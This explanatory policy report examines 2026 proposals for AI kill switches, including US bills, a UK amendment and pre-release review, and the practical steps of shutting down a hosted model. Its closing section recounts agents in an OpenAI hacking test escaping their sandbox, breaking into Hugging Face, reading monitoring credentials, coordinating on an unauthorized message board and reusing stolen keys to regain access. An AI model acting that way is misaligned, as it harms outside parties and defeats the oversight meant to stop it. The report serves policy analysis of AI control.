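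The order Anthropic received on 12 June would probably not have met his conditions. It concerned cyberattacks, one of his four risks, but officials acted on a report from Amazon, a competitor, and had published no standard for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. But a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers, and the rule would also let the government block Anthropic's own products. The rule could still hurt a new competitor just large enough to need the tests.

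### Three kinds of review

Much of the argument over the name "kill switch" comes from treating different kinds of review as one. The table applies the five questions to a purely advisory review, one that a model must pass before release, and one whose approval officials can later withdraw.

| Question | Advice only | Approval before release | Approval that officials can withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
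| Who holds it? | The developer, which can ignore the advice | Officials | Officials have the legal power; the developer of a hosted model has the controls |
| What triggers it? | The developer's own decision after a bad result | A refusal, or no answer | New evidence, or officials changing their minds |
| What does it reach? | Whatever the developer chooses | One unreleased model | A model in use, except for copies that others hold |
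| How fast does it act? | At the developer's pace | The model is off from the start | Within hours, if the developer obeys |
| What state does it leave behind? | No change unless the developer acts | Older models running, and the new one still with its developer | Users without a service they may depend on |

Advice alone is not a kill switch on any of the five questions. It may be hard to refuse when the adviser has other powers, but any stopping then comes from those powers, not from the advice.

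It is tempting to call approval before release a kill switch because a model stays off until officials approve it. An understaffed office could therefore block a product without deciding to. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline after which a developer may release the model if it has heard nothing. The 30 days in the executive order are not such a deadline, because the order doesn't provide for an answer.

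This design also does little about danger inside the company, because a developer waiting for approval can keep running the model on its own servers. Two of Amodei's four risks, loss of control and automated research, could therefore cause harm before any release. Someone worried mainly about hackers misusing a model might accept that.

Approval that officials can withdraw comes closest to a kill switch, since it can stop something that is already running. It also raises the problem of the safe state again. The FAA let aircraft land, and an agency withdrawing an AI model might similarly give hospitals a week to switch to another one, unless the danger was too immediate to wait. Withdrawing approval would mostly fail for open-weight models, as a recall would.

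The American system in 2026 was advisory in name only. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 looked like having to get approval before release, and Anthropic's with Fable 5 looked like having approval withdrawn, although the law did not require either company to get approval. Two cases in one month are limited evidence, but they suggest that critics were right to worry about what officials could do, and that "kill switch" fits the export order much better than the review.

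### License, recall and prior restraint

Other names may describe these powers better, but each implies something different about who has to prove what. In American law, the differences are roughly as follows.

| Name | Who has to make the case? | What can the company do about it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License | The company must show that its product meets the standard | Challenge a refusal at the agency, and then usually in court |
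| Recall | The government must show a defect or danger if the company resists | Contest the order, while the product was lawful to sell in the meantime |
| Prior restraint | The government must overcome a strong presumption that the restraint is unlawful | Get a prompt decision from a judge |
| Kill switch | Nobody, because whoever holds the switch can act first | Complain afterward |

"License" is the fairest name for approval before release, and Conner's "de facto licensing" describes what happened to OpenAI well. But the term makes the government's process sound fairer than it was in one respect. A drug company that the FDA turns down receives a formal decision with reasons, and can ask for a hearing and then go to court. OpenAI had no decision to appeal, because the government had not legally refused it anything.

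The word "recall" fits the withdrawal of a released model. If a carmaker refuses to recall a car, the US government has to prove the defect in court. Putting that burden on the government seems fair when officials have already had a chance to examine the product, but the word suggests a slower process than the June order.

"Prior restraint" is the most loaded of the three. In American constitutional law, it means stopping speech before publication, which courts almost never allow. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is not protected speech. Calling AI review a prior restraint therefore implies that it's probably unconstitutional. Mowshowitz doesn't seem to mean this, since he thinks a well-designed version for the most powerful models is a good idea and will eventually be necessary.

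Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. The nearest precedent is from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export license to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide again. A developer would find it harder to argue that releasing a model's weights is speech, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation. A hosted service doesn't publish its model's weights, although the answers it gives might count as speech.

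Whether a company can challenge a restriction in court matters more than whether the restriction is called a kill switch. The 2018 export-control law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a company in Anthropic's position would mostly have to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Conner wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and court review whichever law officials use. The government could still act quickly in an emergency, but it would have to explain itself soon afterward.

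## July to December 2026: proposals to write an AI kill switch into law

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. A similar but weaker bill reached the Senate in September, and a member of Britain's House of Lords proposed an emergency power the same month.

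*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two recent events as reasons for the bill: OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Lieu wanted the government to have a clear authority and process instead.

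The first event cannot have inspired the bill, though. The draft that Lieu's office posted is stamped the afternoon of 13 July, at least several days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the hack. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* dates that disclosure to the week of the bill's introduction. *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, relays the concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The stamp counts against that, although the hack certainly helped the sponsors get attention. The June order is a more likely influence on the drafting.

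### Which companies the bill covers

Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
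- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

California's SB 1047 also used a threshold of $100 million, but it had a second test based on the number of calculations. The new bill has no such test, so the amount of computing needed to reach its threshold changes with prices. If a model took $120 million worth of computing to develop and cloud prices then fell by a third, the same computing would cost $80 million. The bill doesn't specify whether it would still cover the model.

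The revenue test also lags. A new company that released its first model in February 2027 and earned $2 billion from it by December would have had no revenue in 2026, so the bill would not cover it until January 2028. The test keeps small companies out, but a model's revenue last year is a poor guide to how dangerous it is now.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterward, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that protects computer networks. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the models can do and how companies distribute their weights. A later Secretary could therefore lower the initial $500 million threshold.

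The bill lets officials redefine the companies and technology it covers, but it fixes the definition of an incident in the statute. That limit is important because the definition determines when the government can step in. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that CISA would also decide which incidents the bill covers, but the text doesn't give CISA that power.

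### What companies would have to be able to do

The Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more outputs
- end users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky
- shut the technology down

The third ability has a surprisingly low trigger, because the risk can be of a serious incident or of breaking any law or the company's own terms of service. An official could therefore name an account that might be about to violate the terms of service, and the company would have to be able to suspend it. The text doesn't clearly require the company to suspend the account without an emergency order, but an account holder might reasonably want it to rule out such a requirement.

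Lieu's office and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* also list throttling, meaning slowing the model or limiting its use, among the abilities that companies would have to maintain. But in the bill's text, throttling is one of several graduated measures that the Secretary only has to consider requiring. The others include disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

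The bill's best answer to the problem of the safe state is moving services to a backup. A hospital, for example, could fall back on last year's model. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But an official could consider both points and still write a rule requiring only an off switch.

The schedule is also odd, because the compulsory rule is due 90 days after enactment, while CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies could therefore have to meet the requirement about three months before they see the government's advice on how to do it.

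### The emergency order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could include any of the four actions above.

The bill defines a covered incident as any of the following, outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

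- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs

Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. The fourth is very broad, because the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives examples, such as an AI system accessing its own weights without permission, but doesn't limit the definition to them. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug, and the agent deletes the test that revealed the bug so that the program appears to work, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Under a literal reading of the definition,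 this is the same kind of incident as a model copying itself to another country.

A sensible official would not shut down a model over a deleted test, and the proportionality requirement should prevent it. But companies must also report every covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. If minor failures count as covered incidents, CISA could receive so many reports that it misses the important ones.

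A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". Officials would check compliance by audit or inspection. Preserving the weights makes the shutdown reversible and lets investigators study what went wrong, but it also leaves a dangerous model in storage.

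After giving a company notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary could fine it up to $2 million a day for violating the bill's general requirements and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. These fines are large for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company earning $20 billion a year from its models takes in about $55 million a day. If an order covered all its models, paying the maximum fine would cost the company less than obeying. The government would probably rely more on its other remedy, having the Attorney General ask a court to order the company to comply.

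There is also a possible loophole. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but a company whose off switch failed during an emergency might argue that the failure was a technical defect and that it had 30 days to fix it without penalty. Congress could close the loophole by excluding emergencies from the grace period.

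### The text applied to three cases

The definitions sound as though they cover the events that the sponsors cited, but it's worth checking them against specific cases.

The Secretary can act only if a covered incident "has occurred". If researchers find a way around a model's safeguards but nobody has used it for an attack, there has been no incident yet. A model that answers a forbidden question has not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything, and nobody has been hurt. Officials faced roughly this situation with Fable 5 in June.

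The government's best argument would be that a jailbroken model is behaving contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", one of the bill's examples of losing control. But if the researchers found the jailbreak through structured testing, as researchers usually do, the exclusion for testing would probably apply. So the bill would probably not have authorized the June order, although Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by both events.

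Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, said in the same press release that it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The text refers to evidence of a credible risk only where it describes the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare. The emergency power applies later, after something has gone wrong.

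Whether officials should be able to act before an incident depends on how much they can be trusted. If they could act on a risk alone, they might prevent the first disaster, but they could also shut down a model because of a prediction that nobody can check. The bill lets them act only after an incident, but it defines "incident" so broadly that one might soon occur.

The bill would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again. Lieu complained that export control law was awkward to use, much as the sponsors of S. 3480 had complained about section 706 in 2010. Like their bill, the AI bill has the weakness of adding a more specific power without limiting the older one.

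The emergency power may not apply when an unreleased model leaves a test environment, because it excludes structured testing. Tom's Hardware pointed out that, for this reason, an event identical to the Hugging Face hack would not appear to trigger the power. Roll Call quotes OpenAI as saying that the hack occurred "during an internal evaluation".

The Secretary could argue that a test ends once the model is inside another company's live systems. The bill defines red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as testing "in a controlled environment", and that environment is no longer controlled. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define and which need not be controlled, so a company would have a decent case that the evaluation was still running.

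The exclusion has a good purpose, which is to protect testing. Testers deliberately try to make models misbehave, and a company would have a reason to test less if it had to report every success to the government and might receive a shutdown order as a result. But the bill could protect testing without excluding escapes, for example by exempting only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

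Whether the bill covers unreleased models depends on how one reads its definitions. The requirement to offer the technology to third parties helps determine which companies the bill covers, but the bill defines "covered technology" only by the cost of the computing power. A company that already sells a large hosted model is therefore a covered entity, and its unreleased models could be covered technology too. On this reading, the bill would not cover the same models at a company that had raised money from investors but sold nothing.

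That second company could be just as dangerous, because its model could cause harm without any customers, either while doing research inside the company or by escaping before anyone has bought access to it. A test based only on the cost of computing would cover that company.

The bill doesn't cover people, including criminals, who download an open-weight model and run it on their own servers for their own purposes, because they have no customers and no revenue from it. A large cloud company that runs a copy for paying customers could itself be a covered entity if it earns $500 million a year from the model.

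It's less clear what the bill would require of the developer. A developer that only publishes weights probably isn't a covered entity, because a download is not much like a hosted service. But some developers publish weights and also sell access to a version they host. The bill would require them to be able to "shut down such technology", and unlike the final version of SB 1047, it doesn't limit this to copies they control. Read strictly, it would require them to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, which is impossible. The Secretary could fix this in the annual rule, since the bill makes the distribution of weights one of the factors to consider, but it would be simpler for Congress to add a few words to the bill.

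The sponsors seem to have had hosted models in mind. Rep. Ted Lieu argued on 6 August that Congress had to act because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without authorization (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### Who decides, on what evidence and with what appeal

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) summarized the problem with such proposals as uncertainty about who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who orders it, since it gives that decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but much less clear about when a shutdown is justified.

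Under the bill, the Secretary has to determine that an incident has occurred, but the text sets no standard of proof and doesn't require the Secretary to show the company the evidence. This matters a great deal for incidents that depend on an AI system's "intention", which is harder to verify than ten deaths. The company that built the system will often know more about it than the government does.

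The public might learn even less. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the determination and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline. Nonpublic information that a company submits is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption protects trade secrets and security details, but it would also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

The appeals process is quick at first. Suppose the Secretary orders a company to shut down a model at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027:

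- The company has until noon on Wednesday, 3 March, to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The model stays off in the meantime.
- If it asks at the last moment, the Secretary has until Monday, 8 March, to decide.
- If the Secretary doesn't answer, the bill treats this as a refusal.
- The company has until 30 April to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The first appeal goes to the Secretary, who issued the order and can reject the appeal by doing nothing. It might still be useful if the company can show a simple mistake, such as that the wrong model was shut down. For anything more contentious, the company would need to go to the court. The bill doesn't appear to require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first, and the court could presumably suspend the order under its ordinary powers. But the bill sets no deadline for the court, and a company could lose many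 of its customers in a week offline.

Only the company can use this process. A hospital or a small software business that depended on the model could not appeal under the bill, even if the company decided that an appeal wasn't worth the trouble. Anthropic complied with the June order without suing, but a customer, Legion, went to court.

Perhaps the most serious omission from the AI Kill Switch Act is an expiry date for orders. Under S. 3480, emergency measures lapsed after 30 days unless the government renewed them, and the amended version eventually required approval from Congress. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would last until the Secretary lifted it or a court set it aside. A similar 30-day limit would force officials to justify a long shutdown and would hinder them very little in a real emergency.

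Even so, the bill would give a company more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commerce Department acted under no published standard for AI models, and the export-control law blocks the usual way of challenging a federal agency. The bill would list triggers, require proportionality and give companies an explicit right to go to court. Someone worried about government abuse could reasonably prefer it to the current situation, if it also stopped officials from going back to export controls whenever the new process was inconvenient.

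Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, is not persuaded. He told Reason that a government kill switch over any information or communications technology would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if somebody abused it, and he raised First Amendment concerns. The danger is greater for AI models than for most machines because people use them to write, search and argue. A Secretary who disliked a model's political answers couldn't cite them as a covered incident, but might be able to cite some other unintended behavior, since every large model has some and the definition doesn't require it to be serious.

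Critics have also compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, including in a CyberScoop commentary. The comparison is weak because with Clipper, officials could obtain the keys to decode a call by themselves. As Anadolu Agency explains, this bill would not give Homeland Security access to a company's servers or its own shutdown button. The company would carry out every order. An attacker could still try to misuse the company's shutdown controls or impersonate an official, but large hosted services already have such controls.

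### Whether the legal minimum would become the maximum

Thierer's other main objection is that the bill could lead companies that are already careful to meet the government's standard and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. He called this "a sort of false baseline of safety".

The bill requires a company to maintain the technical capability to shut down its AI systems, but it doesn't require regular drills to show that the shutdown works under pressure. A company could write a shutdown procedure, assign somebody to it and never test it under those conditions. If the law accepted that, an executive might find it harder to justify paying for more.

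But the argument depends on competition already pushing companies to do more than the minimum. Customers can't easily see whether a company could shut down its model, and they usually choose a model for its abilities and price. If a company has no working off switch, even a modest standard would be an improvement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the bill on the grounds that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary would also have to revisit the rule every year, so the minimum could rise.

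As an example of the harm regulation can do, Reason argues that years of approvals and paperwork for commercial drones in the United States let China dominate the market. That is better evidence about licensing than about this bill, which would let a company release a model without permission as long as it could turn the model off. Thierer's point that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems is stronger, though the bill's conditions don't mention nationality, and a Chinese company with enough American customers would be reluctant to ignore the law.

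Supporters expect the opposite effect on business. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicted that developers who can stop their AI agents will win customers in riskier fields. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build the controls. A law is probably still needed because some of the harm from a runaway system falls on people who aren't customers, as it did with Hugging Face.

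### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, said his AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he said the developer, not the federal government, would be responsible for activating it.

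Kennedy's switch avoids most of the objections about government power, because no official could use it against a company or its users. But it brings back the problem that a company has little incentive to turn off its own product. Kennedy mainly feared a system that improves itself until people can no longer control it. A company might well stop such a system if it understood what was happening, since its own staff would be in danger too. It would be more tempted to wait if the evidence were ambiguous and a competitor were close behind.

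On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. A News and others reported that the Senate had blocked the bill. This is procedurally correct, but senators did not vote on the bill, and Paul's objection doesn't show how much support it had.

Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a broad requirement. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes drug prescriptions. A requirement for every "advanced" model could cover such software, depending on how the law defines "advanced." The thresholds in the House bill would exclude most makers of prescription software, because few earn $500 million a year from a frontier model. A large search company would have more reason for concern, because it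 could easily meet the thresholds.

Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he expected another study to cause delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reported that Kennedy considered his bill imperfect but necessary, and doubted that lawmakers would get off their "ice cold, lazy butts" without it.

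Kennedy's bill had poor prospects even before Paul objected. Stanciuc (2026) reported the day before, in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators didn't expect any of the main AI bills to move. The others were Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. By 29 September talks on a joint bill had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that senators might not even introduce one before the November election.

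Lieu wanted Congress to pass the House bill in 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, as S. 3480 did, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a better position to get it passed, since Democrats will control both houses and he co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. The president could still veto the bill.

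### California and Britain

Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, issued an order on the subject on 18 September, two days after Kennedy's attempt. A governor's order can direct state agencies, but it generally takes a statute to impose a lasting duty on private companies. The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause overriding state laws on AI safety, so if California passed its own shutdown requirement, a company might have to comply with both.

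In September, the British Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government intervene if an AI model malfunctioned. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) quotes him calling it "a necessary emergency kill switch" and arguing that the government lacked a clear legal power to order a shutdown. British ministers can already order internet and phone providers to suspend service, but cutting off a network to stop one model would do far more damage than shutting down the model alone.

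Two recent warnings helped him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just written that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and his colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned with a similar warning. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security and told Parliament that he had given the AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

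But the government rejected the proposal later that month. A spokesperson gave these reasons:

- Britain "cannot simply turn AI off".
- Blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.
- Companies are responsible for making their products safe and for investing in security.
- The AI Security Institute was already studying the risks, and the bill would improve the security of essential services, including data centers.

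Officials added that they were considering more targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

The second reason is valid but limited. The leading American models run largely on computers abroad, where a British order couldn't reliably stop them. If a model in Virginia attacked a British power company, blocking British customers' access to the model might have no effect, since it wouldn't be attacking through their accounts.

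The government's statement shows that the power would be limited, but it doesn't show that Britain would be better off without it. Clement-Jones had proposed the power as a last resort for a malfunctioning model, and it could be useful for that without turning off all AI. An order could help if the model was running in a British data center, or if British hospitals were relying on a model that had started giving dangerous answers.

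Relying on the AI Security Institute also has a weakness, because the institute depends on companies giving it their models. LBC cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute and given access only to vetted American organizations. A powerful model could affect Britain even if the institute had never tested it. A legal power to shut down a model would not give the institute access to it, but ministers could use that power if voluntary cooperation failed.

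### Why sponsors now want the name

Lieu and Moran put "kill switch" in the title of their 2026 bill. Its powers are fairly similar to those in a bill by Lieberman and Collins, who published a fact sheet in 2010 to persuade people that theirs was not an internet kill switch.

| Question | S. 3480 of 2010, as amended | AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds it? | The president declares an emergency; a Homeland Security official chooses the measures | The Secretary of Homeland Security has the legal power; the company has the controls |
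| What triggers it? | A current or imminent attempt to disrupt a covered system | A determination that a covered incident has occurred |
| What does it reach? | Named systems whose loss would be catastrophic | AI systems of companies above the cost and revenue thresholds |
| How fast does it act? | Owners must comply immediately | As soon as practicable, with no deadline in hours |
| What state does it leave behind? | Measures lapse after 30 days unless renewed | The weights preserved and users notified; no expiry date |

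Both bills would let the Department of Homeland Security give orders to private companies without asking a judge first. The newer bill is narrower because it applies only to AI, but it's more explicit about shutdowns and has no time limit. So a milder power can't explain the change of name.

More likely, people feel differently about the thing being switched off. Americans used the internet every day and didn't regard it as a threat, so the obvious person to fear was the one with the switch. Lieu, by contrast, describes AI models that go rogue and resist human intervention. If the machine is the danger, a kill switch sounds protective again, as it does on a lathe. Kennedy also presented it as protective when he said that a kill switch is "basically an emergency shut-off".

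The idea is also popular. Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Support might have been lower if voters had been told that the Secretary of Homeland Security would control it, but the poll helps explain why a politician would choose the phrase.

The name "kill switch" fits well for the half of the bill that covers a company's ability to stop its own hosted model, which is close to an emergency stop. The other half would give the government a legal power to issue orders, much like the one the Commerce Department used in June. Calling that power a kill switch makes it sound faster and more certain than it would be.

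The term also makes it easy for opponents to compare the AI bill to the 2010 internet bill. Reason describes the 2010 bill as a proposal for an "internet kill switch", although its sponsors didn't call it that, and uses its failure as a warning about the AI bill. In 2020 Rand Paul used "kill switch" as a hostile name for a presidential power he wanted to repeal, and in 2026 he blocked a bill whose sponsor used the term to promote it.

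## What an order to switch off an AI system could and could not stop

If the AI Kill Switch Act were law and the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a company to shut down a hosted model, the company would have to turn off several things. It could probably cut off its customers within minutes, but finding every version of the model could take longer. OpenAI was still finding versions ten days after it began shutting down a family of models in July 2026.

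### Five steps for a hosted model

The quickest step is to revoke users' access. A hosted model's servers check that each request comes from a valid account, so the developer can make them refuse every request. This cuts off customers and any agents they have built on the model, but the developer's own staff may still reach the model another way.

Stopping inference goes further, because it shuts down the software that runs the model. A language model writes its answers a small piece at a time, so engineers can stop it in the middle of a sentence. They have to shut down the software everywhere the model is running, including in research and testing.

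An agent can't choose its next action without a model, but whatever it has already started may continue. If it has rented a server and left a program there that sends an email every minute, the emails will keep going out after the model is switched off, because the program doesn't need the model. Somebody has to find the program and stop it. They also have to cancel any passwords and keys the agent obtained, or another agent could use them.

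If the software doesn't respond, someone can shut down the servers. This may also stop other models on the same machines and erase evidence that investigators need. The system may then start again elsewhere, because data centers commonly use software that restarts failed programs on other machines. Engineers have to turn off that software before shutting down the servers.

The weights are still on disk after the system is switched off. To secure them, the developer has to find every copy, including backups and intermediate versions saved during training, then move them to restricted storage and change the keys that protect them.

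The developer may rent a cloud company's servers and run the service itself, or the cloud company may sell access to the model to its own customers. The exact division depends on the contract but is roughly as follows.

| Step | What may continue afterward | Control if the developer rents the servers | Control if the cloud company sells access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revoke access | The developer's internal use | Developer | Cloud company, for its own customers |
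| Stop inference | Programs that agents have already started | Developer | Usually the cloud company |
| Halt agents | Anything they left on other people's systems | Whoever runs each agent, often a customer | Whoever runs each agent, often a customer |
| Shut down servers | Copies of the model elsewhere | Developer or cloud company | Cloud company |
| Secure the weights | Copies that somebody has already taken | Developer, on the cloud company's disks | Each company, for the copies it holds |

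An order sent only to the developer could therefore miss part of the system. The cloud company is also a useful backup, because it can cut the power even if the developer refuses to act or has lost control of its software. But the company may not know which of the developer's thousands of rented machines are running the model, so without the developer's help it might have to turn off all of them.

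Businesses that use a hosted model have the least control, because it runs on machines outside their buildings that they can't switch off themselves. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies now ask AI vendors to include a way to stop a system in the contract.

### When other people have copies

If a customer runs the model on its own machines, the customer controls all five steps for that copy. The Pentagon was in this position with Claude Gov. An order to the developer would stop only future versions, so officials would have to order the customer to switch off its copy. That is practical when a dozen known organizations have copies, but with thousands of customers, the developer would need to build a remote stop or an expiring license into the software, similar to those researchers have proposed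 for chips.

Models with published weights are harder to switch off. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that his bill, as written, would not affect these open-weight models, according to his office. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they want after downloading it. The sponsors might later add such models to an alert system.

Officials could still order cloud companies to stop hosting the model. This would affect people who rent their computing power, but not people who own it. A model with 500 billion weights, for example, would take up 500 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A server with eight AI chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, has 640 gigabytes and can hold the model. A medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could own such a server and run the model without a cloud company.

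A thief who steals a model's weights has good reason to hide them and ignore any order. Officials would have to find the machine running the stolen copy and seize it, or get a cloud company to turn it off. An order is even harder to enforce if the machine is abroad, as the British government argued when it rejected Clement-Jones's proposal. Shutting down the official version could even help the thief, because people defending against the stolen copy would lose access to the model while the thief kept using it.

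The developer therefore has to secure the weights before an emergency. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, somebody could copy the 500-gigabyte file in about 67 minutes:

500 gigabytes × 8 = 4,000 gigabits, which takes 4,000 seconds

In July, about three days after identifying its own models as a likely cause of the attack, OpenAI reported that it had locked down their weights.

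### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents in the tests got out of the isolated environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them solve their exercises. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the main dates:

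- **27 June:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. The on-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
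- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **19 July:** OpenAI received another alert, and responders began stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably behind the attack and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.
- **23 July:** OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights.
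- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the research model and others derived from it. It's unclear how this differed from the shutdown two days earlier.
- **29 July:** OpenAI found one more version from the same family and shut it down.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the details of the shutdown come mainly from OpenAI.

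An order to switch off the AI system behind an attack is useless if nobody knows which system it is. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. An official with the power to shut down any American model on 16 July would not have known which one to choose. Shutting down all of them would have caused enormous disruption, and the attack was already over.

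Hugging Face ended the attack without anyone turning off a model. It closed the weakness that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and canceled stolen credentials. Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

OpenAI could have stopped its own tests at any time. Stopping the test that staff looked into on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI restarted testing even after the more serious discovery on 5 July. But a longer pause might have given someone time to understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

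Responders did not begin stopping the tests until about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. During that time, agents took control of an underlying server and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. One agent solved its exercise three minutes before the stop began.

There were also many agents to stop. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate isolated environment, used an unauthorized message board between 7 and 13 July. Finding and stopping them one at a time would have been slow, so on 20 July OpenAI blocked the whole evaluation from running.

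In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, ended six programs and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They had to do this because agents running on a different model had already found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had turned off only the first model, the next one could still have found the keys.

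### What a shutdown breaks

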